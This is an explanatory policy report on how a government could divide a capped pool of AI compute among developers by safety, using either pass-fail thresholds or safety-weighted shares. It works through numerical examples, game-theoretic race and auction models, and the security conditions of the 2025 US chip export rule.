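# Dividing capped AI compute by safety: pass-fail thresholds or safety-weighted shares

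## Two ways to tie a compute allowance to safety

Compute is the computing power that AI developers use to train their systems and run them for customers. Engineers measure it by counting either the specialised chips that supply it or floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Because the most capable AI systems have needed a great deal of compute, some researchers and campaigners want governments to limit how much developers may use. A government that capped the total would have to divide it among competing companies, and it could tie each company's allowance to safety in two ways. Under a pass-fail threshold, a developer would have to meet a minimum level of safety to receive any compute. Under a safety-weighted share, the government would score each developer's safety and give higher scorers more.

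As far as is publicly known, no government has tried either design on the compute of its own developers. In 2025 the United States included quotas and security conditions in its rules for AI chips, but those rules covered exported chips. Evidence comparing the two designs therefore has to come from proposals for AI, one formal model, and other fields where governments already allocate permits or money according to measured performance.

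### Why compute is a candidate for rationing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for governing AI through compute. Training a leading system takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw large amounts of power, so a regulator can find the activity. Because chips are physical objects, governments can count them and keep them from particular users. A handful of companies also control several steps of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold, because anyone with a copy can make another. Only one developer can use a given hour on a given chip, so compute, unlike an algorithm, can be divided into shares.

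Rationing works as an incentive only if developers want more than they have, and they seem to. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary of the 2024 report, put the growth in the compute behind notable AI systems at a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which the developer Anthropic states that demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity. (Several of the nineteen authors of the 2024 report worked at OpenAI, which Heim and colleagues themselves mention as a reason for readers to be suspicious.)

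Compute rules have limited reach because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer operations, and some specialised systems never needed many. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past improvements in algorithms and works out how many of them researchers could still have found under a given cap. It concludes that caps alone would probably not slow such progress dramatically. So any rule for dividing compute applies mainly to the largest developers when they are building or running their largest systems.

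Scarce compute does not by itself make developers careful. Sastry and colleagues expect a limit on chip output to raise the price of compute, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a theoretical model to study how higher prices affect safety when developers split their spending between safety and performance. In this model, if everyone pays the same price, more expensive compute raises safety only if safety responds more strongly to spending on safety than to spending on performance. Otherwise, a cap could make each developer less safe. This is one argument for attaching a safety condition to the cap.

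### What a cap divides

In this report, a cap is the legal limit on the total compute available to all the developers it covers, and an allowance is the part of the cap that one developer may use in a given period. Elsewhere in the AI literature, "cap" often means a limit on each model. *Keep the Future Human*, a campaign text, calls for a hard limit on the amount of computation that goes into any one neural network, together with a limit on the rate of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them give numbers, and the size above which they would ban a training run ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Under a per-model limit, ten developers can each train up to the limit, and one developer's restraint leaves no more room for the others. Under a cap on total compute, a larger allowance for one developer leaves less for the others.

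The ceilings in existing law are weaker still. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every such regime is based on the compute used in training and that none attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model. A cap would have to count both, because one known way to stay under a training threshold is to use far more compute each time the model answers. Gan also quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development and customers.

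How to count compute is open to dispute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in the accounting leave loopholes, and they want standards that do not discourage developers from reducing risk. If safety testing counts against an allowance, for example, a developer that tests more has less compute left to sell.

Sastry and colleagues note that a quota on chips would not by itself let a government choose who gets them, except by pricing some buyers out. Dividing a cap requires a base share for each developer, meaning the share it would receive before anyone considers safety. The base share could depend on past use, a method known in pollution markets as grandfathering, in which each firm gets allowances equal to its historical emissions multiplied by a factor below one. It could also be set by benchmarking, which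 multiplies a firm's output by a standard for how efficiently it ought to produce.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, apply benchmarking to AI with a formula that is close to a weighted rule. A company's allowance is its output in operations, times a benchmark for the power each operation should need, times an "assistance factor" that the authority can set separately for each company. In pollution markets, a factor below one can punish a firm for breaking the previous year's rules, and a regulator could also use the factor for safety. But Bornstein and Bedi want to reward energy efficiency, they cover only inference, and their formula does not rescale allowances to a fixed total, so raising one company's factor increases the total without reducing anyone else's allowance. They would also let companies sell and save unused allowances, which the examples below leave out.

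### The pass-fail threshold

A pass-fail threshold is a minimum safety requirement that a developer must meet to receive its allowance. Safety affects only eligibility, and the size of the allowance follows from the base share. The requirement might be a minimum safety score, which is a regulator's numerical rating of the developer's measured safety performance. It might also be a list of duties or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A regulator could check whether the developer meets the requirement, or leave this to a third-party assessor, an outside body that tests or audits the developer and reports the result.

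Proposals for AI mostly use pass-fail thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments make access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme, which could require companies to notify the government before a large training run and share the results of safety tests. Only companies that complied could keep accumulating these chips, and there would be no partial access. The last and most ambitious proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is a ceiling on risk enforced by outside assessors, and a company would be either under it or over it.

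The lawmaker also has to say what happens to the allowance of a developer that fails. Suppose the cap is 100 units, three developers have base shares of 40, 35 and 25, and the smallest fails. The regulator can retire the 25 units, which leaves the other two with 40 and 35 and a total of 75. Or it can redistribute them in proportion to base shares, which gives the other two about 53.3 and 46.7. Retiring the units reduces service to customers somewhat and slows everyone a little. Redistributing them keeps all 100 units in use by developers that passed, but each of those developers then gains compute when a rival fails.

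A third option is to hold the units back until the developer passes. Sastry and colleagues sketch something similar in their "compute reserve", a public body that would buy most advanced chips and release them after reviewing the evidence on safety, perhaps every six months. In their illustration, the reserve fills half of each order and keeps the other half for at least another six months. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so the withheld chips would be worth less by the time the developer received them. That loss could be a flaw or part of the penalty, depending on what the lawmaker wants.

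### The safety-weighted share

Under the weighted rule the size of the allowance rises with the safety score. The formula is:

allowance = cap × (base share × score^g) / (sum of base share × score^g over all developers)

The numerator multiplies a developer's base share by its score raised to the power g. The denominator sums the same product for every developer, so the allowances always add up to the cap. The exponent g sets how strongly the score counts. With g = 0, scores have no effect and each developer gets its base share. With g = 1, a developer whose score is 1.5 times a rival's gets 1.5 times as much compute per unit of base share. With g = 2, it gets 2.25 times as much, because the formula squares the scores.

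In this example, developers A, B and C have the base shares above (40, 35 and 25) and safety scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cap is again 100 units, and the pass-fail threshold is 0.5, which C meets exactly.

| Developer | Base share | Score | Pass-fail rule | Weighted, g = 1 | Weighted, g = 2 | Weighted, g = 1, B's score at 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.9 | 40 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 50.3 |
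| B | 35 | 0.6 | 35 | 30.2 | 24.6 | 32.3 |
| C | 25 | 0.5 | 25 | 18.0 | 12.2 | 17.5 |

All three pass, so the pass-fail rule returns the base shares, and A gets no extra compute for its much better score. With g = 1, the weighted figures are 40 × 0.9 = 36, 35 × 0.6 = 21 and 25 × 0.5 = 12.5. They add up to 69.5, so A gets 36/69.5, or 51.8 per cent of the pool. With g = 2 and the same scores, A gets nearly two thirds of the pool and C gets less than half of its base share. The choice of g therefore has a large effect on the shares, and it is a political choice about how unequal they should be.

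The last column shows the effect of a fixed pool. B improves its score by a tenth, from 0.60 to 0.66, and gains about two units. Roughly one and a half of them come from A, whose allowance falls to 50.3 though its own safety has not changed, and the other half unit comes from C. If all three developers improved by a tenth at once, no allowance would change. Developers therefore have a reason to keep up, since one that doesn't improve while its rivals do loses allowance. But the industry as a whole could become much safer and receive no more compute unless the government raised the cap.

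### Combining the two

A combined design uses a pass-fail threshold to decide who is eligible and safety-weighted shares to divide the compute among those who pass. With the scores in the table, it gives the same result as the weighted rule because every developer passes. If C's score were 0.49, below the threshold, the weighted rule alone would still give it 17.7 units. Even a score of 0.1 would leave it with about 4, which may be too many if an assessor considers its systems dangerous. The combined design gives C nothing in either case, and if the regulator redistributes C's share by weight, A and B get 63.2 and 36.8 units.

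A lawmaker who found these swings too large could apply the weights to only part of the cap. If 80 of the 100 units were divided by base share and the other 20 by the formula with g = 1, A, B and C would receive 42.4, 34.0 and 23.6. A would gain 2.4 units over its base share instead of 11.8.

The nearest thing to a domestic precedent is Singapore's rationing of data-centre capacity. The country stopped new data-centre building in 2019, relaxed the ban in 2022 with a pilot competition, and awarded 80 megawatts in 2023, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. In the second round, bidders had to meet fixed requirements, such as getting at least half of their power from approved green sources and keeping total energy use to no more than 1.25 times what the computing equipment itself consumes. Officials then compared the bids "holistically", according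 to a fact sheet from the Singapore Economic Development Board (EDB), *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). Four of more than 20 proposals won, with 50 megawatts each, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026).

Singapore's bidders had to meet a minimum standard, and better bids had a better chance of winning, but the four winners got equal amounts however good their bids were. The criteria were strategic, economic and environmental, and did not include AI safety. The winners were data-centre operators, which are not necessarily the companies that train the models. Singapore's example shows that a government can ration domestic computing capacity by merit, but it offers little guidance on how to score safety.

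### Four questions for every case

The programmes from other fields differ from AI in many ways, and asking the same four questions helps to keep the comparison fair. One question is how strong the incentive is, meaning how much a developer gains by becoming safer and at which scores it gains anything. When B improves from 0.60 to 0.66, it gains two units under the weighted rule and nothing under the pass-fail rule, though a fuller answer needs a model of how developers respond.

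Measurement burden is the effort needed to know the score well enough. Under a pass-fail rule, an assessor has to determine which side of a threshold each developer falls on, so precision matters only near the threshold. The weighted formula needs a score for every developer, and the ratios between scores have to be meaningful. Suppose an assessor used a scale on which every score was 0.5 higher, so that A, B and C had 1.4, 1.1 and 1.0. Their order and the gaps between them would not change, but with g = 1, A's allowance would drop from 51.8 to 46.9. Few safety tests have a natural zero that would settle which scale is right.

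The two designs also differ in litigation risk, the chance that developers sue and win. Under a threshold, a developer that misses the passing score by a hundredth of a point has a whole allowance to sue for. Weighted shares put less at stake in a single decision, but they give every developer a reason to contest its rivals' scores as well as its own. If a court ordered the regulator to lower B's score from 0.66 back to 0.60, the regulator would also have to recompute A's and C's allowances, possibly after B had already used the extra compute.

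The last of the four questions, and perhaps the hardest for AI, is whether a design rewards real reductions in risk or only good records. Sastry and colleagues call allocation a blunt tool because it depends on reliable advance information about which developers are likely to do good or harm. Developers can easily inflate some of the obvious indicators. Gan points out that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, which makes models more powerful, and that genuine safety research can also make models more powerful. If a score counted the compute that a developer labels as safety work, B could reach 0.66 by changing labels, and the formula would still take one and a half units from A.

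## A model of AI regulation that compares a threshold with a reward for exceeding it

How strongly a design rewards safety depends on how developers respond to it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) models that response as a game. Two of the team, Bornstein and Bedi, also proposed the cap-and-trade formula for AI described above. The paper compares a pass-fail threshold alone with a design in which developers that pass also compete for a reward. The game concerns permission to release an AI model, and the reward is something like a tax credit, so the results need adjusting before they apply to compute.

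### The set-up

The regulator in the model sets a minimum level of safety, which the paper calls compliance, and bars any AI model that falls short. Each developer chooses how much to spend on making its AI model safer, then submits it for testing. More spending always makes it safer. Developers can't recover the money if the regulator rejects their submission, so the game is an all-pay auction, in which losers as well as winners pay their bids. The bids are the developers' spending on safety.

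A developer that clears the minimum gains the value of releasing its model. In the second version of the rules, it may also win a premium, such as the tax credit or a faster review. Only the developer knows what release and the premium are worth to it, but its rivals know how likely each possible value is. The paper scales the two values so that they add up to at most 1 and assumes that the premium is never worth more than release.

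### With a threshold alone, everyone does the minimum

Suppose reaching the threshold costs 0.5. A developer that spends less loses its money and can't release. A developer that spends 0.5 gets the full value of release, and one that spends 0.6 gets the same value and ends up 0.1 worse off. So every developer that values release at more than 0.5 spends exactly 0.5, and the others stay out. This is Theorem 1. The number of rivals makes no difference, because no developer's reward depends on what the others do.

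### With a premium, they do more

In the second version the regulator pairs the approved models at random and gives the premium to the safer one in each pair. Theorem 2 gives the amount that each developer will then spend:

spending = p + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

Here p is the cost of reaching the threshold, v is what the premium is worth to this developer, and F(v) is the proportion of rivals to whom it is worth less. Developers that value the premium more spend more, so F(v) is also the chance of beating a random rival. The middle term is the developer's expected winnings, and the last term is the part it keeps as profit. The developer spends the rest on safety beyond the minimum. This extra spending equals the chance of winning times the average value that the beaten rivals put on the premium.

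For example, under the paper's formula for evenly spread values, a developer that values the premium at 0.2 and faces a threshold that costs 0.5 has about a 55 per cent chance of winning, so its expected gain is 0.11. It spends half of that on extra safety and keeps the other half, which brings its total spending to about 0.555, or 11 per cent above the minimum.

The profit also brings in developers that would otherwise stay out. A developer that valued release at 0.46 wouldn't pay 0.5 for it, but it would enter if it also expected to keep 0.055 from the premium.

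### Where the 20 and 15 per cent come from

The abstract reports that the auction raises compliance by 20 per cent and participation by 15 per cent over a bare threshold, and calls these results empirical. Bornstein and colleagues calculated both figures by putting assumed developer valuations into their formulas. The valuations were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one case and bunched around the middle in the other. The researchers also ran 100,000 simulated rounds between two developers, which confirmed that a developer loses by bidding more or less than the formula prescribes. The simulations check the algebra, but neither they nor the two figures use data on any company's costs or valuations.

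Neither figure is an average. The paper notes that participation hardly differs between the designs when the threshold is very cheap or very expensive to meet. The 20 per cent is an increase in spending on safety, as the paper's conclusion acknowledges, and need not produce 20 per cent more safety.

In the one experiment with real data, the team trained image classifiers on photographs of faces and raised the proportion of pictures from the minority group in steps of five percentage points, treating the extra pictures as the cost of compliance. A measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.55 with 5 per cent minority pictures to 9.38 with 50 per cent. Compliance therefore rose with cost, but not at a constant rate. The step from 10 to 15 per cent cut the measure by 3.3 points, while the step from 45 to 50 cut it by less than half a point.

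### Moving the auction to a fixed pool

With only a threshold, the regulator gives developers the value of release. The auction adds a premium to that, so part of the gain in participation comes from the larger total reward. Under a compute cap, any premium has to come out of some developer's allowance. Developers as a group would then receive the same compute as before but spend more on safety to get it, so on average taking part would be less attractive than under the threshold alone. The auction should still lead developers to exceed the minimum, because they do so to beat a rival, and they would also compete for a redistributed prize.

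If the regulator holds back 20 of the 100 units as a premium, the base shares of A, B and C fall to 32, 28 and 20. A single random pairing would be unfair with only three developers, and Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times and dividing the premium in proportion to wins. A beats both rivals and B beats only C, so A gets two thirds of the premium and B gets one third. The allowances come to 45.3, 34.7 and 20. C's allowance is a fifth smaller than it would be without the premium, even though C met the threshold.

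Unlike the weighted formula, ranking does not require a scale with a meaningful zero. However, a small improvement may not increase a developer's allowance. If B raises its score from 0.60 to 0.66, it is still second and gets the same allowance. Ranking works best with many closely matched developers, but a cap on frontier compute would cover only a few.

Measurement is a harder problem for the transfer. In the main model, the regulator tests each AI model on data drawn from the same distribution as the developer's own, so both get the same score and no AI model can do well on the test while being unsafe elsewhere. Bornstein and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to standard benchmarks and the rules for clinical trials, and they consider differing data in an appendix. But a developer with a large allowance at stake has a strong incentive to learn what the test contains and prepare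 for it. Even if no developer does this, test results vary slightly from one run to the next, and that variation alone changes how a threshold works.

### What a hundredth of a point is worth

Under a threshold with an imperfect test, a developer's expected allowance is its base share multiplied by its chance of passing. Suppose that test results scatter around the true score in a bell curve with a standard error of 0.05, and that the regulator retires the units of any developer that fails. C, whose true score is 0.5, is exactly at the threshold and passes half the time. Another 0.01 of true safety raises its chance of passing by about 8 percentage points, which adds 2.0 units to its expected allowance, from a base share of 25. B is two standard errors above the threshold and already very likely to pass, so another 0.01 adds only 0.38 units. A is so far above the threshold that it gains almost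 nothing.

Under the weighted rule, a developer that raises its score by 1 per cent increases the numerator of its share by about g per cent, where g is again the exponent on the score. It also increases the denominator, in proportion to the share it already holds, so its allowance grows by about g × (1 − share) per cent. With g = 1, that is 0.48 per cent for A, 0.70 for B and 0.82 for C. The largest developer gets the smallest proportional reward. One that held 90 per cent of the pool would gain only 0.1 per cent, so the rule would give a dominant company little reason to improve.

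The table converts these rates into units of compute for each extra 0.01 of score.

| Developer | Score | Pass-fail threshold | Weighted, g = 1 | Weighted, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | almost 0 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The threshold gives C a much stronger incentive than the weights do. The two give B about the same incentive, and only the weights give A any. The figures in the threshold column depend on the precision of the test. If the standard error were 0.10 instead of 0.05, C's figure would halve to 1.0 and B's would more than double to 0.85. A more precise test concentrates the reward on developers near the threshold, and with a perfect test Theorem 1 applies again and no developer exceeds the threshold.

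These figures describe the incentive at the developers' current scores. The scores they would choose depend on how much of a burden safety is to them. That burden can reasonably be measured in compute, since in Gan's model of a single developer any extra compute for safety has to come from customers or capability research. Suppose that each 0.01 of score requires the equivalent of 0.3 units from every developer, whatever its score, and that developers care only about their allowance minus this amount. Each would then raise or lower its score until another 0.01 added exactly 0.3 units to its allowance.

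| Developer | Threshold only | Weighted only, g = 1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Under the threshold, all three finish about two standard errors above the line to allow for bad luck in the test. The weights keep A and B well above that level but let C drop to 0.41, below the threshold's minimum. C has the smallest base share, so each point of safety earns it less compute than it earns the others. The combined design gets the most safety from C and only slightly less from A and B than the weights alone. It also leaves C worst off, with a gain of about two units after costs, compared with about six under the threshold alone. A slightly higher cost would make C drop out.

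A regulator that doesn't know what safety costs can predict the effect of a threshold fairly well, but the effect of weights rather badly. If safety cost 0.4 units instead of 0.3, the scores under the threshold would barely move, to about 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59. Under the weights, all three would fall by a quarter, to 0.62, 0.59 and 0.31. The exact numbers depend on the simple cost assumption, and real developers also care about safety for other reasons, such as liability and the opinions of their staff.

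### Giving compute to the safer developer

The auction leaves out what developers do with the compute they receive as a reward. They can use it to build the technology that worries the regulator, and A's rivals will notice that A has more of it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, covers this with the model described earlier, in which developers split their spending between performance and safety. Better performance raises the chance of winning the race, more safety lowers the chance of a disaster, and a disaster hurts everyone.

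Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study what happens when a third party makes compute cheaper for one developer, for example by halving its price. In their results, helping the more careful developer often fails to make everyone safer. That developer gets ahead, its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not add enough safety to make up for it. Helping the less careful developer can work better, because it relieves the pressure on the developer most likely to cut corners, while the careful one gives up less safety in response.

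The effect depends on the size of the help and on what "careful" means. If the careful developer is the one that believes safety is hard to achieve, helping it reliably lowers the chance of disaster when its rival thinks safety is very easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When their beliefs differ only moderately, the help can raise that chance instead. A very large subsidy to a single developer pushes the chance of disaster towards zero, because the others can no longer compete and the leader can afford to spend on safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary of the paper, adds that a small lead can be especially bad, since developers that are behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. Jensen and the co-authors tested these claims numerically under many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them in general.

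A weighted rule does give the safer developer a lead, and the model gives no way to judge whether A's larger allowance is a small lead or an overwhelming one. But the rule differs from a simple subsidy in two ways. Under a cap, B and C can't buy more compute to catch up, so their quickest way to gain performance is to take compute away from safety. If they do that, their scores fall and they lose more of their allowance. For example, if B let its score slip from 0.60 to 0.54 with g = 1, it would lose a further 2.2 units, which it would have to weigh against the performance it gained.

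This second difference matters because the same three researchers' later work favours rewards that depend on results. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's summary of that work, reports that subsidies restricted to safety research do better than unrestricted ones. Subsidies for developers that an auditor certifies as meeting a safety threshold, and penalties for those that miss it, can do considerably better still, in both cost and safety. The summary does not quantify the advantage.

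Jensen attributes the difference to timing. A subsidy for developers that already look safe lets them relax once they have it, and their rivals may behave recklessly in response. A certified subsidy depends on how safe a developer is after receiving it. Either way of dividing compute could have the same flaw as the first subsidy. If a regulator scored last year's conduct and handed out this year's compute with no further check, the developer could cut corners all year. It would be safer to release the allowance in instalments and test again before each one.

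Jensen also suggests that developers might welcome penalties, even harsh ones. If every developer would rather be careful but none dares to be while the others race, a penalty that restrains them all leaves them all better off.

### Races that safety scores don't stop

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments in an earlier race model. Safe developers pay a cost and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones move faster and risk losing everything. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, private and public interests conflict in the model when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Developers can give up some of their own speed to slow down unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones. Punishment works under some conditions but can hold back innovation too much. Rewards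 avoid this problem in several scenarios because they speed up safe developers.

A fixed pool removes the choice, since every unit of compute that speeds up A slows down B or C. The total pace depends on the cap. This could be an advantage if the goal is to slow the industry down, but it means findings in favour of rewards don't carry over to weighted shares.

The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is closer to a compute cap, because its firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry splits into more firms, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed and the risk rises. Both designs change how evenly the pool is split. A threshold that C fails leaves two developers instead of three, and weights with a high g concentrate compute in the leader. The model also gives a reason for caution about redistributing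 C's units, since more resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, and whether they make it riskier depends on the size of the market.

Safety requirements can also make developers race harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and finishing earlier improves its chance of winning at the others' expense. When they race, they put half of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would extend the time to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

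Gan then forces every developer to raise its safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute. They respond by moving all their remaining compute into capability research, raising its share from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 per cent, but it would be 4.1 per cent under the common rule with the same safety work. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not an estimate, and takes several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The model also gives developers no income from customers during the race, so they give up customer service more readily than real companies would. Still, a developer that passes a safety test or earns a high score may feel free to go faster. A cap limits this, but a developer can still move compute from customers to research within its allowance.

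Without a cap, whether developers hold back depends partly on what they expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the danger from getting ahead of safety is low, both race. If it is high, a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival doesn't, so all-out racing isn't stable. In between, racing and restraint are both stable because each firm does best by matching the other. Published, enforced allowances might tip this middle case towards restraint, though the paper doesn't model them.

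It does show that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can build a stronger system in private and its rival sees it only after a delay, restraint breaks down in part of the middle range once the delay is too long. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent and a firm would often stop if its rival did, but slow detection can lead both to carry on until disaster. Faster detection isn't always better, because a firm that will quickly find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. Firms can't work on safety in either paper's model, so the papers can't settle whether thresholds or weights are better. They do suggest that a regulator needs to check quickly how developers use their allowances, as well as how safe the developers were when they received them.

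A fixed pool also creates a rivalry over safety research that none of these models includes. Suppose A finds a way to make AI models safer, and publishing it would raise B's score from 0.60 to 0.66. Under the weighted rule with g = 1, A loses 1.5 units by publishing. Under a threshold with redistribution, A loses by publishing only if the method helps C to pass, but it then loses 13.3 units. If the regulator retires the units of developers that fail, A loses nothing by sharing. Developers do publish safety research to build their reputation and attract staff, and a regulator could help offset the loss under the weighted rule by adding points for publishing.

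### Safety work that the score misses

So far the score has stood for safety itself, but in practice a regulator can measure only some kinds of safety work. For example, it may be able to test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests but have little idea how well the company supervises the AI systems it uses internally.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in 1991. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure the results of only some. Tying pay more closely to the measured results draws effort towards those tasks and, if the tasks compete for the worker's time, away from the others. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect whatever the tests don't cover. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the employer may do best to pay a flat wage, even if it can measure one of the tasks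 perfectly.

For compute, the figures for how strongly each rule rewards a higher score also measure how strongly it draws developers away from unmeasured work. If any developer could raise its score by 0.06 by moving staff from internal supervision, which the regulator can't see, to refusal training, which it can, the weighted rule with g = 1 would give A 1.6 more units, B 2.0 and C 1.7. The threshold with a standard error of 0.05 would give C about 9.6 more units, B 0.8 and A none. So the threshold gives developers close to the line a very strong incentive to make this move and leaves the safest one free to use its own judgement, while the weights give every developer a moderate incentive.

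Which scheme is worse depends on why A is safe. If A does unmeasured safety work because its managers believe in it, the weights will tend to crowd that work out, while the threshold won't affect it. If A works on safety only when rewarded, the threshold gives it no reason to do any more, measured or unmeasured. Few people outside a company can tell which motive it has, and a new chief executive might change it.

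Bornstein and colleagues let the regulator combine multiple measures of safety into one number. This helps only with kinds of safety that someone can measure, and developers will then put their effort wherever the score is easiest to raise. A regulator can weaken this incentive by applying the weights to only part of the cap. If 20 of the 100 units were weighted, B would gain 0.4 units instead of 2.0 from the move to refusal training, but its reward for real improvements would shrink by the same factor. Banks that calculate their own risks and refineries that report their own injuries have faced this trade-off for years, and their reported figures are evidence of how strong the incentive can be.

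## The 2025 US chip quotas and their security conditions

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It rationed advanced AI chips for much of the world, but data-centre operators that met a security standard could get more. The rule covered only exports, and the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply, but it is a detailed example of how officials have written a pass-fail threshold for compute.

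### The quotas

The rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. BIS would normally approve shipments to a short list of close allies and refuse them to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. It would ration shipments to all other countries.

BIS counted the rations in total processing performance (TPP), a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip rates about 16,000 TPP. BIS's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* allowed each rationed country a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 49,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval up to that ceiling and refuse applications beyond it. A country that used up its ration in 2025 would get nothing more until BIS and three other departments raised the ceiling at an annual review. Some countries could receive up to twice as much if their governments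 gave the United States assurances.

An operator could get past the country ceiling by becoming a "validated end user", and there were two kinds. A universal validated end user had to be based in the United States or one of the listed allies, and a single approval covered its data centres in many countries. BIS's conditions allowed it to place at most 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the listed countries, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside them. A US company also had to keep at least half at home. A US company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 250,000 of them outside the listed countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full amount.

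National validated end users were mostly companies based elsewhere, and each approval covered one country. Each approved company's ceiling was a fixed amount, which the White House put at the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years when it announced the rule. That was more than six times what all the ordinary buyers in a rationed country could share.

BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's ceiling, and validated end users did not need a licence for each purchase. Approving one operator as a validated end user therefore did not reduce the number of chips available to others in the same country. The diffusion rule was gentler than a domestic cap would be, because operators did not have to compete for a fixed pool of chips.

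### How an operator would have won approval

An operator first applied to BIS. BIS's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization* lists what the application had to cover, including the operator's owners, its links to governments and armed forces, the chips it wanted and why it needed them, the address of each data centre, and plans for cybersecurity and staff access. National applicants also had to list current and potential customers and explain how they could show that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Someone with legal authority to bind the company had to sign a statement that it would obey the limits on use, keep records and let US officials inspect the site.

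The security standard was long and specific. Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's requirements for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Server rooms could not have windows. Each data centre needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet staff and remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. Some conditions left more to judgement, since an applicant could satisfy the first of them with a "credible plan" instead of a track record.

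The rule required an accredited outside assessor to attest every year that the data centres met the FedRAMP-based standard. BIS took both the standard and the assessors from an existing federal programme, so it did not have to devise its own test. But operators would have had until January 2026 to meet the main security requirements, eight months after the rest of the rule was due to take effect, so some could have received chips before anyone had fully checked their security.

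A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce made the decision. BIS's *End-User Review Committee Procedures* gave it 30 days from the circulation of a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. Approval needed a unanimous vote, so any one department could block an operator, though an agency that disagreed with a decision could take it to a higher committee. Removal needed only a majority. National applicants based outside the listed allies also needed their government to have an arrangement with Washington, so a company could meet every security requirement and still be rejected for diplomatic reasons.

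Approved operators then had to report their chips every February and August, facility by facility, including any they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. They had to tell BIS if they stopped meeting a requirement, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. A universal validated end user also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

An operator that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or everywhere, and BIS could refuse it further chips or licences. The conditions did not require it to hand back chips it already had. The penalties would therefore mainly limit its growth, which would matter much more to an operator planning to expand than to one that had finished building.

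### Whether any condition concerned the models

None of the 19 conditions required anyone to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, prepare a safety case or report how a model behaved. A few did concern models. Validated end users needed permission to train the most advanced models controlled by the rule if the training took place outside the listed countries. They could fine-tune such a model (train it further for a particular purpose) outside those countries if this took no more than a quarter of the original training operations.

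Other conditions protected model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. Operators had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a well-defined interface. The conditions also barred operators from letting their chips support censorship, unlawful surveillance and military users in embargoed countries.

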